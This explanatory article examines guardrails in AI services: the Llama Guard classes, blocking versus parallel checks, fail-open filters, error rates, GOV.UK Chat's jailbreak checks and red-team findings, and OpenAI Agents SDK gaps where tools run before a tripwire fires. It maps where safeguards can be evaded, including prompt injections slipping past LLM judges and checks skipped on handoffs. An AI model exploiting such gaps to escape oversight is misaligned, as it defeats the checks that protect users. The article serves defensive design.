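# Guardrails in consumer AI services: medical advice, general safety and spam checks, and when they run

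## What guardrails check and when they run

In a service built on a large language model, a guardrail is a check outside the main model's own reply that can stop, change or redirect a conversation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have guardrails, as do health apps and government chatbots. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) counts simple lists of banned phrases as guardrails, along with classifiers (models that sort text into categories), second models that judge whether an output is acceptable, and monitors that can halt a model while it runs code. Engineers call a language model prompted to do this judging an LLM judge. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) defines guardrails more broadly as "detective controls that aim to steer your application", and its worked example is a filter that keeps a chatbot about cats and dogs from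 talking about horses.

Guardrails are separate from the main model's own training to refuse. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) treats them as two lines of research, one that builds safe behaviour into the model, for instance by training it on people's ratings of its answers, and one that puts modules around it. Claude has both for conversations about suicide. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains the model to respond with care and gives it instructions on sensitive conversations in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. A small, separate classifier scans the conversation, and when it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, the website shows a banner with helplines.

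Long conversations are one reason to use separate checks as well as safety training. OpenAI has found that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so the model may correctly point to a hotline early on but become less reliable later. A separate check can avoid this by reading only the newest message, and OpenAI's 2023 guide reports that some customers build theirs that way. An LLM judge is only partly independent of the main model because it is a language model too, and the guide warns that a prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions) may get past both. Reading only the newest message also leaves out context, which matters much more for some checks than for others.

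### Three classes of check

General safety checks look for content such as violence, hate, sexual material and weapons, and they can usually detect it from a single message or reply. In an example from OpenAI's moderation guide, the filter passes a message from a user who says they would kill for a cup of coffee and flags one from a user who wants to hurt some people and asks how. The filter has no other information about either user.

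Medical checks need more context. A package leaflet can answer a question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. But if the same user mentioned kidney disease ten minutes ago, a direct answer becomes personal advice, and if they said they no longer want to live, the question may signal a suicide risk. A medical check may also have to work out whether symptoms suggest an emergency, which often depends on how they combine. An aching arm is usually minor, but with a tight chest it may be a sign of a heart attack.

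The relevant context may also come from another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries and some further training improved the safe-response performance of ChatGPT's then default model by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran over several conversations. OpenAI designed those tests to be hard, so the gain in everyday chats could be quite different. The result still suggests that a check is much less effective when it reads only one message.

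A single spam message may contain no evidence that it is spam. An invitation to a shop's sale is ordinary marketing when one person asks for it, but five thousand near-copies from forty new accounts are spam, and only a system that looks across all of them can detect that. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes two methods that work at this level. One summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries to find concerns about an account. The other compares activity with typical usage to find unusual spikes. The content of a single conversation can still help, and Anthropic also has a classifier that can detect when a user may be trying to generate spam.

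A product's label is not enough to tell which class its checks belong to. Red Hat's *Deploy a privacy-focused AI assistant* presents a demonstration assistant for patient services with four guardrails, which check for personal data such as Social Security numbers, for inappropriate language, for attempts to manipulate the system, and for gibberish. None checks whether the medical content is safe.

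### A published list: Llama Guard's S1 to S14

Most companies keep their full rules private, but Meta publishes the class list for Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers that developers can download and run themselves. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for the 2025 version, defines fourteen classes based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that MLCommons sorts its hazards into three groups: those that can lead to physical harm, those that are unlikely to cause physical harm but can still lead to crime or other damage, and those that are harmful only in certain settings.

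| MLCommons group | Llama Guard classes |
|---|---|
| Physical | S1 Violent Crimes, S3 Sex-Related Crimes, S4 Child Sexual Exploitation, S9 Indiscriminate Weapons, S11 Suicide & Self-Harm |
| Nonphysical | S2 Non-Violent Crimes, S5 Defamation, S7 Privacy, S8 Intellectual Property, S10 Hate |
| Contextual | S6 Specialized Advice, S12 Sexual Content |
| No separate class in AILuminate | S13 Elections (AILuminate puts voting advice under specialized advice), S14 Code Interpreter Abuse (Meta's own addition) |

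The list goes into the classifier's prompt as plain text, so a developer can rewrite the definitions or add classes by editing the prompt. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* contains a task description, the classes, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The classifier outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated classes. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions returns "unsafe" and the code S9. Meta has also extended the list. An earlier version had eleven classes and did not include defamation, elections or code interpreter abuse.

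Specialized Advice (S6) is the class that covers medicine. Meta's definition covers any reply that contains specialized financial, medical or legal advice, or that presents dangerous activities or objects as safe. MLCommons accepts such advice if it comes with a disclaimer, but it tells its human annotators to check only whether the reply contains advice and a disclaimer, not whether the advice is accurate. A reply that gives the wrong dose therefore passes if it has a disclaimer, while one that gives the correct dose fails without one. Meta's wording has no exception for disclaimers, so on a literal reading it would flag most of what a health assistant is meant to do. Partly for this kind of reason, MLCommons treats the class as contextual, which means that whoever applies the standard can switch it off where it does not fit.

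Llama Guard's categories also don't identify users who need help but have broken no rule. S11 covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, and the other definitions likewise describe bad responses. Llama Guard can classify users' messages too, but a message describing the symptoms of a stroke violates none of its categories. Anthropic's banner classifier, by contrast, detects when someone needs help. It even flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide, which no sensible policy would forbid.

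Llama Guard has no class for spam. Its S2 class mentions fraud and scams, so it would cover a phishing letter, but no class concerns volume or repetition. Other general-purpose filters have the same gaps. OpenAI's moderation guide lists spam prevention as a common use of input moderation, but none of its thirteen categories is for spam or medical advice. Microsoft's default policies for the OpenAI models it hosts cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection. A company that wants medical or spam checks will mostly have to build them or buy them elsewhere.

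### Where a check sits and when it runs

An input check screens the user's message, and an output check screens the model's reply. For its Claude Fable models, Anthropic also checks files, search results, memory and other material the model takes in, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

A check's position determines what it can examine. In an invented example, a user writes to a health assistant, "My chest has been tight since this morning and my left arm aches. Can I take an antacid and wait until Monday?" An input check can flag the symptoms before the model replies. An output check can examine the reply itself, letting it through if it tells the user to call an ambulance and blocking it if it recommends an antacid. Meta likewise argues that input filtering catches problems early, while output filtering gives the model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. In some of Meta's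 internal tests, input filtering cut violations more than output filtering did and also produced more refusals.

When a guardrail runs is a separate choice from what it checks. A blocking check must finish before the next step starts or before the user sees anything. A parallel check runs while the main model is working or after its reply is on the screen. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library describes three stages: "preflight" checks run before the model, "input" checks run alongside it, and "output" checks run on what it has written.

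Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a check takes half a second and the model takes one second to produce its first words and eight to produce the full reply. The time to first token (a word or part of a word) is the wait between sending a message and seeing the first piece of the reply. Without any checks, it is one second here.

With a blocking input check, the model doesn't start until the check finishes. A user who asks a harmless question sees the first words after a second and a half. If the check flags the chest-pain message, the model never starts, and the service can show emergency advice after half a second.

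With a parallel input check, the check and the model start together. The check finishes before the first words of the reply appear, so a harmless message isn't delayed, and for the chest-pain message the service discards half a second of the model's work. OpenAI advises developers to accept this waste when speed matters more, and to hold the model back until the check finishes when starting it would be too costly or risky. If the check takes three seconds, the reply has been on the user's screen for two seconds before the service can withdraw it.

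A blocking output check adds the most delay because it has to wait for the whole reply, leaving the user with an empty screen for eight and a half seconds. The alternative is streaming, which shows the reply piece by piece as the model writes it, while a parallel output check runs and can cut the reply off. A person with chest pain may then read that an antacid should be fine before the check stops the reply.

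A check can also run after the conversation ends. This is too late to help someone having a heart attack, but it often suits spam checks, because the evidence has to accumulate first. For example, Microsoft can suspend or end a customer's access for recurring or severe abuse, which it has to judge from more than one message.

Product documentation uses "parallel" for several arrangements and does not always make clear which one it means. In OpenAI's 2023 guide, the check and the model run at the same time, but the program holds the finished reply back from the user until the check passes. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, a component that sits between an application and a model, runs several checks in parallel with one another, and the model starts only after all of them finish. The delay is therefore set by the slowest check rather than by the checks' combined running time. If a developer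 configures Traefik to check replies too, it holds back the whole reply, which prevents streaming.

### When a check fires, and when it breaks

Engineers use the term "tripwire" for the signal that reports a violation and halts the run. In OpenAI's library, a tripwire stops the program by default, but a developer can suppress it and handle the violation another way. What the user then sees varies a lot.

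The bluntest result of a guardrail check is a refusal or an error message. Replacement text is a little friendlier. For example, the chatbot in OpenAI's 2023 guide answers a question about horses with a fixed line saying it can only discuss cats and dogs. A crisis check usually adds something, such as a banner, and the conversation can continue. Anthropic's banner draws on a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, and Anthropic may also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for moments when suicidal thoughts come up.

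A service can also hand the conversation to another model. When a check blocks certain requests to Claude Fable, Anthropic's apps by default rerun them on an Opus model and notify the user. According to Anthropic, if users turn this off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. OpenAI announced that it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) confirms that it now moves sensitive conversations to safer models.

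Some guardrail responses are invisible to the user. When a classifier suspects spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation to steer the reply without stopping it. A check may also just write a log entry for a person to review. If a Claude user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation, and Anthropic disables the account after confirming that it belongs to a minor. Developers can also use shadow deployment, running a check on live traffic and recording its results without acting on them, to count its mistakes before they affect users.

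Checks sometimes crash or take too long. A check fails open if content passes when this happens, and fails closed if content is blocked. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response still has the usual success code, so a developer can tell that filtering was skipped only by looking for an error message inside the response. Traefik's component fails closed, so an error in any check stops the request.

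When a check breaks, OpenAI's library can either let the conversation continue or raise an error. The default, "fail-safe mode", continues and reports that no tripwire fired, while "fail-secure mode" raises an error. These labels are confusing because a developer could easily take "fail-safe" to mean that users stay protected, when it means that the service stays up. The right choice depends on the product. Continuing without the check may be reasonable for a filter that keeps a shopping bot on topic. It is much harder to defend for the only crisis check in a mental health app, though an app that stops responding to a person in crisis is also a bad result.

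### Counting the mistakes

A check that works exactly as its developers intended will still make mistakes, and for some rules this is mathematically unavoidable. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any string of text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide every case of the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for idealized rules about whether a text is true or what it would lead a perfectly literal reader to do. The proof sets no minimum on the average error rate, so a guardrail can still be very accurate in practice. The sensible recommendation that follows is to state which errors are tolerable, at what rate, under what use and against what kind of attacker.

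Three numbers describe those errors. Recall is the share of real violations or emergencies that a check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real violations or emergencies. Many classifiers produce a score, and a developer chooses the threshold above which a message is flagged. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, for example, uses the probability of the first word of the classifier's answer as the score for "unsafe". Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless messages.

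Precision depends heavily on how rare the real cases are. For example, a hypothetical service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are real emergencies, and its check has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All messages | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

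Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%, even though most people would call this check excellent. For half the flags to be correct, the developers would have to lower the false-positive rate to roughly 0.1% without losing any recall.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, half the rate in the example above. At that rate, the same check's precision falls to about 4.5%. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

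Published classifiers can also perform much worse than 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% when it checked English replies. Its recall across seven other languages was 43%. These figures are averages over many classes of violation on test material, so they may not carry over to live emergencies. If the English figures did hold for the 100,000 messages above, the service would get 69 correct flags and almost 11,000 false ones.

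Low precision is acceptable when false alarms do little harm. A helpline banner over a discussion of a sad novel is a small nuisance, so nine unnecessary banners for each useful one may be a fair trade. Nine wrongly blocked answers would be harder to accept, and nine wrongly closed accounts harder still. Anthropic's billing for blocked Claude Fable requests follows similar reasoning. When a check blocks a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the few categories, such as biology, where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

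## GOV.UK Chat: answers that wait for every check

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for questions about public services such as tax, benefits, driving and childcare. It answers from the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website, and people use it through the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website and the app, built the chatbot with blocking checks, so users see no part of an answer until the whole answer has passed. GDS has published its engineers' reasons for parts of this design and the results of two public pilots.

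### One question, step by step

The launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI*, lists "I've just had a baby. How can the government help me?" as one of the questions the chatbot should handle. A mother might send this with her email address, hoping someone will write back.

The first check looks for personal data without using a language model. A program compares the message with regular expressions, which are patterns for particular kinds of text. Text with an @ symbol in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and sixteen digits in a row count as a payment card number. If anything matches, the program rejects the message and tells the user. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of how the system worked in October 2025, this happens before the system saves the question to its database.

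Pattern matching is fast and takes little compute, but it catches only formats someone has written a pattern for. The mother's name would probably get through. GDS accepts that later steps will process such data, and relies on the output check to catch it if it appears in the answer.

The mother removes her address and sends the question again. This time the system stores it and starts work on an answer, and the app shows that a reply is on its way. A language model now checks whether the message is a jailbreak attempt, which tries to manipulate the chatbot into producing something outside its intended use. The model outputs either a pass or a fail.

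In a step that GDS calls question routing, another call to a language model picks the response strategy that suits the user's intent from a fixed set. The user may be greeting the chatbot, asking for advice or asking a question that government guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. The mother's question is broad, but guidance can answer it. If she instead asked whether to go back to work in March or take the full year off, the router should recognise a request for advice, which the chatbot does not try to give.

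The router is partly a guardrail, although its main job is to improve answers. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the router's purposes include protecting against harmful or irrelevant questions and giving users a constructive way forward when the chatbot can't do what they ask. GDS's documentation puts both the jailbreak check and the router before the answer is written, but does not specify which comes first.

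The system then searches for relevant guidance. In October 2025 its index held about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. The system compares meanings rather than exact words, so a search about having a baby can return a page about maternity pay. The main model receives the best passages, with instructions to use only those, and writes an answer with links to its sources.

The mother still sees nothing, because the output check has to run on the finished answer first. The app displays the answer if it passes. If it fails, she instead sees a message that her question triggered a guardrail.

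The full route therefore includes at least four calls to a language model, for the jailbreak check, the router, the answer and the output check. The October 2025 record lists only one language model for these tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. If the same model wrote and checked the answers, the check may have missed some of the model's own mistakes. GDS may have changed this since then. Its lead product manager wrote in March 2026 that the team uses smaller models wherever possible.

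### One call for many rules

The output check tests an answer against a numbered list of rules in a single call to a language model. The rules exclude, for example, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the engineers' documentation from the Government Digital Service (GDS). If the answer breaks no rules, the model returns "False | None". If it breaks rules 3 and 4, for example, the model returns "True" and those numbers, which the program translates into the rules' names. Llama Guard's output is similar, but GDS writes its own rules and gives them to a general-purpose model.

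The Government Digital Service (GDS) added this check after red-team testers, who try to make a system misbehave, exposed problems that the engineers didn't think they could fix by rewording the chatbot's instructions. GDS's July 2024 decision record, *Output guardrails*, compares three designs.

| Design | Advantages listed | Drawbacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate call for each rule | Transparency and flexibility | More tokens, higher costs, longer delays and pressure on rate limits |
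| One call for all the rules | Fewer tokens, lower costs, faster responses and less pressure on rate limits | Less transparency, and a complex prompt that may fail |
| A fine-tuned model, trained further on example questions and answers | Accuracy and tailored responses | Extra running costs, retraining and a large training set |

The engineers chose a single call to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they were using at the time. It had shown good accuracy in their tests, and it took less time and used fewer tokens than separate calls. They also had to meet the deadline for the live pilot. The record gives no accuracy figures, and the engineers noted that they couldn't make an evidence-based comparison with a fine-tuned model without finishing one. Their tests therefore support the choice as practical but don't show that a combined check is the most accurate.

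Checking ten rules in one call saves tokens, because ten separate calls would each have to include the same answer. Each call would also count towards the provider's rate limit, which caps how much a customer can use in a given period. A single call is less certain to save time, because separate calls can run in parallel, as Traefik's checks do. The decision record lists delay as a drawback of separate calls, but it is unclear from the record whether the engineers ran them in parallel or one after another.

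Separate calls are easier to adjust, however. If the rule on political rhetoric blocks too many answers, a developer can rewrite that prompt and leave the others alone. In a combined prompt, changing one rule may affect how the model applies the rest, so the developer should test them all again. The numbers in the output restore some of the lost transparency by identifying which rule the model flagged. Engineers can also paste the prompt into Anthropic's testing tool and prompt the model to explain its result, though an explanation produced afterwards may not give the real cause.

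Users get less information than the engineers do. The team considered telling users which rule an answer had broken but chose a single general message, so a person with an innocent question may not know what to change.

The engineers were particularly worried about false positives, because wrongly blocked answers would make the chatbot less useful. They recognised that missed violations would also harm users, but considered this acceptable in a closed pilot. That was reasonable with a limited group of users, but it does not justify the same tolerance in a public service. GDS has not published the output check's recall or false-positive rate from either pilot.

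Separate checks could produce more false positives in total. If ten checks each wrongly flagged 1% of answers, and their errors were independent, together they would block almost 10%. A combined check avoids this build-up, but its false positive rate could still be high if the long prompt makes the model less accurate.

The engineers said they chose the single call "in the first instance". In April 2026, after GDS had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, the documentation still described a single check against multiple rules.

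### What the pilots found

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has tested the chatbot with the public twice. The first pilot, on the web, began in November 2024, and 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people used a test version of the app and asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of both.

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question. GDS attributes the increase to its data scientists and to improvements in the underlying models, so the increase does not measure how well the guardrails work.

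The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. The other 12% could include false positives from the guardrails, mistakes by the router and searches that failed to find the right page. GDS doesn't break the figure down, so the 2024 worry about false positives is still hard to assess.

In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The Government Digital Service (GDS) lists only 45 survey responses for the app study, which would make each percentage uncertain by more than ten points. GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports similar results from an early test in 2023, in which nearly 70% of users found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The two groups may not be comparable, but better accuracy does not seem to have led to a clear rise in satisfaction.

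Slow answers may be part of the reason. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, which GDS found users would accept, though it wanted faster answers. In a separate study, 144 participants gave feedback on answers at four speeds and in three response modes. They were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers, and streaming also tested well. GDS hasn't published the scores or the speeds it tried, so it is unclear how much a second or two would affect satisfaction.

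It is also unclear how much of the average 10.7-second delay comes from the guardrails, because no published source separates the time spent writing an answer from the time spent checking it. GDS says that it puts accuracy first and that the newest models have been more powerful but slower, which suggests that the checks are not the only cause. If the output check took one second, removing it would cut the average to 9.7 seconds and few users would care, but a four-second check would add a much larger delay, and removing it would cut the average to 6.7 seconds.

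### The 508 jailbreak attempts

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots and reports that its guardrails prevented all of them. If each attempt was a single question, they made up about 1.9% of users' questions. The result is encouraging, but other attempts may have succeeded without being counted.

GDS has not explained how it identified the 508 attempts, and the count can't include any that went undetected. If GDS counted only messages that a guardrail had blocked, the success rate would have been 100% no matter how many others got through.

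People reading the logs could find some of the missed cases. During the web pilot, the team reviewed and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, about 4.5% of the total. If these were a random sample and none contained a successful jailbreak, the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, would be about 0.28% (roughly three divided by the sample size), or 66 successful jailbreaks in the whole web pilot. The true number may well be zero, but the review could not establish that. GDS also doesn't say that the sample was random or that the reviewers were looking for jailbreaks.

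The Government Digital Service (GDS) is more cautious elsewhere. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a post about jailbreaking, it acknowledged that it had seen the problem in internal testing and that it remained possible. The October 2025 record describes later tests with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and a separate security assessment. In both cases, the assessors found the chatbot resilient overall but noted that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. The 508 figure is best read as meaning that GDS knows of no successful attempt.

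Red-team tests can give better evidence because the testers know every attack they made, including those the guardrails missed. The Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* also describes a GDS tool that runs individual parts of the chatbot on test questions and compares the results with the expected ones. With a good set of known attacks, such tests could measure the jailbreak check's recall, but GDS has not published a figure.

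The Government Digital Service (GDS) has made most of the chatbot's code public but keeps the prompts and some of the guardrail settings private. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the prompts contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot should not do, which could embarrass GDS, and that its own tests showed access to the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. Keeping them private is a sensible precaution, but it means the public can't see the full list of rules, and the guardrails might be noticeably weaker if the prompts leaked.

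### Why streaming would need different guardrails

GOV.UK Chat shows the whole answer at once, so users wait an average of 10.7 seconds before seeing any of it. GDS is considering streaming, but expects it to take substantial work because some of the guardrails would need to be redesigned.

If answers were streamed, the checks on the user's message could stay as they are, since they finish before the model starts writing. GDS might save some time by running them during the search for guidance, as other products run input checks in parallel with other work. The output check is harder to combine with streaming because it needs a complete answer. If it ran only at the end, the user would already have seen the text. The app could delete a rejected answer, but the user might have taken a screenshot or acted on it, and a mistaken statement from a government service can be embarrassing even if it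 is visible for only a few seconds.

The alternative is to check the answer in pieces as it arrives, which works better for some rules than for others. A short fragment can be enough to detect an email address, but judging whether a sentence amounts to advice may require the surrounding text. For example, an answer might begin, "You should apply before your baby is born," and continue, "if you want the payments to start on the date of birth." The first part sounds like personal advice, but the full sentence explains a rule. Checking only the first part might block a correct answer, while waiting for the rest brings back some of the delay.

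Checking an answer in pieces would also weaken the case for combining the checks in a single call. An answer in five pieces would need five calls, each containing the full list of rules, and the calls would be longer still if each had to include the earlier text. GDS would then face some of the token costs and rate limits that its engineers had tried to avoid in 2024. It could run the combined check less often, or run it only on the finished answer and use simpler checks along the way, but in either case users would see some text before it had passed the full check.

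### Since the 2026 launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. In the weeks after the quiet release, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed as well as in the recent pilot, but gives no new figures for accuracy, speed or jailbreaks. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, put the app's registered users at 563,000 that month. Not all of them will use the chatbot, but the potential audience is more than fifty times the size of the web pilot, so even rare guardrail mistakes could now affect many more people.

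The Government Digital Service (GDS) has not announced a move to streaming since the launch. In August, its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) described a loading state that appears while the system prepares a response. The team's next priority was to help people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI.

GDS has also not published any change to how the chatbot handles medical questions or messages about self-harm. The chatbot's general rule against giving advice may cover a user who asks whether to stop taking a medicine, and the private list of rules may contain a more specific one. But GDS's public guidance and its posts since the launch don't explain what happens when a user describes a medical emergency or suicidal thoughts.

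This matters even for a chatbot that mostly answers questions about tax and benefits. Someone might ask how to appeal against a decision to stop their disability benefit and add that they can't see a reason to go on living. The jailbreak check should pass the message, because the user isn't trying to manipulate the chatbot. The router could reasonably treat it as a question about benefits, and the output check could approve an accurate answer about appeals. The user would then get no crisis support, even though every check had worked as described, unless one of the private rules or prompts covered the situation.

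The Government Digital Service (GDS) is working on ways to hand users over to staff in the relevant government department, partly because some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their personal information. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) presents these handovers as a way to get questions to the right person or digital service. Staff might also notice what the checks had missed. Users could be handed over when a check detects a crisis, but GDS has not described the handovers as a crisis service.

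## OpenAI's Agents SDK: checks that run beside the model

GOV.UK Chat makes every user wait for its checks, though most are asking about tax or childcare and mean no harm. The alternative is to start the check and the main model together and discard the model's work if the check finds a violation. OpenAI recommended this in 2023, and it is now the default for input checks in the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building services whose models can take actions as well as write replies. Discarding a reply wastes little, but actions are harder to deal with, and a developer raised this problem within weeks of the toolkit's first release.

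### Start both, keep one

In the cats-and-dogs chatbot from OpenAI's 2023 guide, a small model checks whether the topic is allowed while the main model writes a reply. If the topic isn't allowed, the program cancels the reply and returns a fixed message. Otherwise the user gets the reply once both tasks have finished, so an allowed question takes as long as the slower task, usually the main model's reply.

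In the guide's own demonstration, the printed log shows that the check finishes before the main model starts, rather than running alongside it, because the code calls OpenAI's service with a function that holds up the whole program until an answer arrives. For the question about horses, the program already had the check's verdict but still fetched a complete reply from the main model before acting on that verdict. The user waited for both calls, and the developer paid for a reply that nobody read. An ordinary blocking check would have been faster and cheaper for that question. The bug is easy to fix but easy to miss, because the chatbot still gives the right answers.

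The guide then adds an output check. A second model scores the reply from 1 to 5 for how strongly it recommends particular breeds, and the program blocks anything that scores 3 or more. One of the three test messages, a request for advice for a new dog owner, was meant to pass both checks, but the reply scored 3 and the program blocked it. The log doesn't include the reply, so it's unclear whether the check was wrong or the main model had named some breeds. OpenAI advises developers to choose the threshold by running the check on a set of test messages and counting how often it blocks acceptable replies and how often it misses unacceptable ones.

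### What the toolkit checks

In the Agents SDK, an agent is a language model with instructions and usually tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up or change something. Suppose an online pharmacy builds an assistant with a tool that places repeat orders. A user writes, "Order three more boxes of my painkillers. I won't need anything after this week." The user could be about to go on holiday or could be planning suicide, and the pharmacy has a crisis check that should flag the second possibility.

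The check is a function that receives the same input as the agent and returns a result with a yes-or-no tripwire field. If the field is "yes", the SDK raises an error and halts the run, and the pharmacy's program decides what the user sees next. The check runs alongside the agent by default, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version of the SDK. If the developer sets "runInParallel" to false, the check has to finish before the agent starts.

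The check is ordinary code, so it can have bugs. The first example in the same documentation is meant to stop users from getting help with maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it would let homework requests through and block everything else. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a newer-style guide to the same feature, has the condition right. A developer who tested one forbidden message and one permitted message would notice the error immediately.

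Whether a check runs also depends on which agent the developer attaches it to. Many services use several agents, with one passing the conversation to another, which OpenAI calls a handoff. Input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output. If the pharmacy's reception agent hands over to an ordering agent, and the crisis check is an input check on the ordering agent, the check never runs on conversations that start at reception, even if the developer has set it to block.

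An output check can't prevent a bad order either, because it always runs after the agent has finished. By the time it checks a reply such as "Your order is on its way", the agent has already placed the order.

Developers can also attach tool guardrails, which run before and after every call to a given tool. A guardrail that runs before the call can allow it, reject it with a message or trigger a tripwire, and one that runs afterward can replace what the tool returned. According to the Python version of *Guardrails*, tool guardrails don't run on handoffs, on OpenAI's hosted tools, such as web search and file search, or on the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands or edit files. Shell commands can delete files and web pages can contain prompt injections, so a developer who uses these tools needs another kind of protection.

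### How the blocking option arose

The toolkit's first versions had no blocking setting. In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, posted on the toolkit's GitHub page on 29 March 2025, a developer with the username rach (2025) proposed a change that would have made the agent wait for its input checks every time. The example was an agent that can manage files, with a check meant to prevent it from deleting any. Because the check ran at the same time as the agent's first step, the agent might delete a file before the check finished.

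A project maintainer at OpenAI closed the proposal three days later. The maintainer replied that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers who wanted to wait could run the check in a separate step before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the answer was that running them together reduces delay, because the agent has already made progress if the check passes. This is reasonable for developers who know about the behaviour, but rach was surprised enough by it to write a fix, and others probably never noticed it.

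In a second complaint, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc reported that in version 0.1.0 the check correctly raised its error, but OpenAI's record of the run showed tools still being called afterwards. rach's worry came from the design, since no check can stop a tool before reaching a verdict, but here the check had already reached one and the run should have ended.

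OpenAI eventually added a "run_in_parallel" setting for input guardrails, written by another outside contributor. It appears in the notes for version 0.6.0, as listed by NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates. According to OpenAI's release history (2026), that version came out on 18 November 2025, almost eight months after rach's proposal, which OpenAI never merged. Guardrails still ran in parallel by default, so existing services kept their speed, but developers who needed a check to finish first could now change the setting.

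OpenAI took longer to fix the problem of tools that kept running after a tripwire. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists an April 2026 fix that stops tools in streamed runs once the SDK knows that an input check has fired, but it can't prevent a tool from starting before then. OpenAI has released dozens of versions since, the latest in November 2026, and its documentation still warns that in parallel mode the agent may have run tools before the check fires.

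### An order can't be unsent

Suppose the pharmacy's crisis check takes 900 milliseconds (ms). The main model produces its first words at 600 ms and has written a call to the ordering tool by 800 ms. When the check fires at 900 ms, the SDK halts the run, the program discards the reply, and the user sees a helpline instead, but the order is already in the warehouse's system.

Stopping the run doesn't stop the order, because the two happen on different computers. tianpan.co's *The Downstream API That Kept Writing After the User Cancelled the Conversation* (2026) describes the same problem when a user presses the stop button. The browser disconnects, the model stops writing and the program shuts down its loop, all correctly. But a tool had already sent a request to another company two seconds earlier, and that company's server completes it because it receives no signal that the conversation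 is over.

The pharmacy could send a second request to cancel the order, which may work if nobody has packed it yet. An email has no equivalent. This is why the 2023 pattern was safe and the same pattern in an agent may not be. The cats-and-dogs chatbot could only produce text, and its program held the text back until the check had passed. (A service that streams its replies gives up that protection as well, because the user may already have read part of the answer.)

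Some tools are harmless enough to run before the check finishes. If the assistant looks up the pharmacy's opening hours and the check then blocks the request, the service has only wasted a database query. A web search is slightly riskier because it may send the user's words, which could include a diagnosis, to another company.

The timing also limits the danger, because a tool can't start until the model has written a call to it. If a check takes 400 ms and the model needs 600 ms to produce its first word, the check will finish before any tool can start. But to rely on this, the developer would have to know how long the check takes at its slowest, and a check that usually takes 400 ms may take two seconds when its provider is busy. In many services the check is itself a call to a language model, so it may not be much faster than the agent it is supposed to stop.

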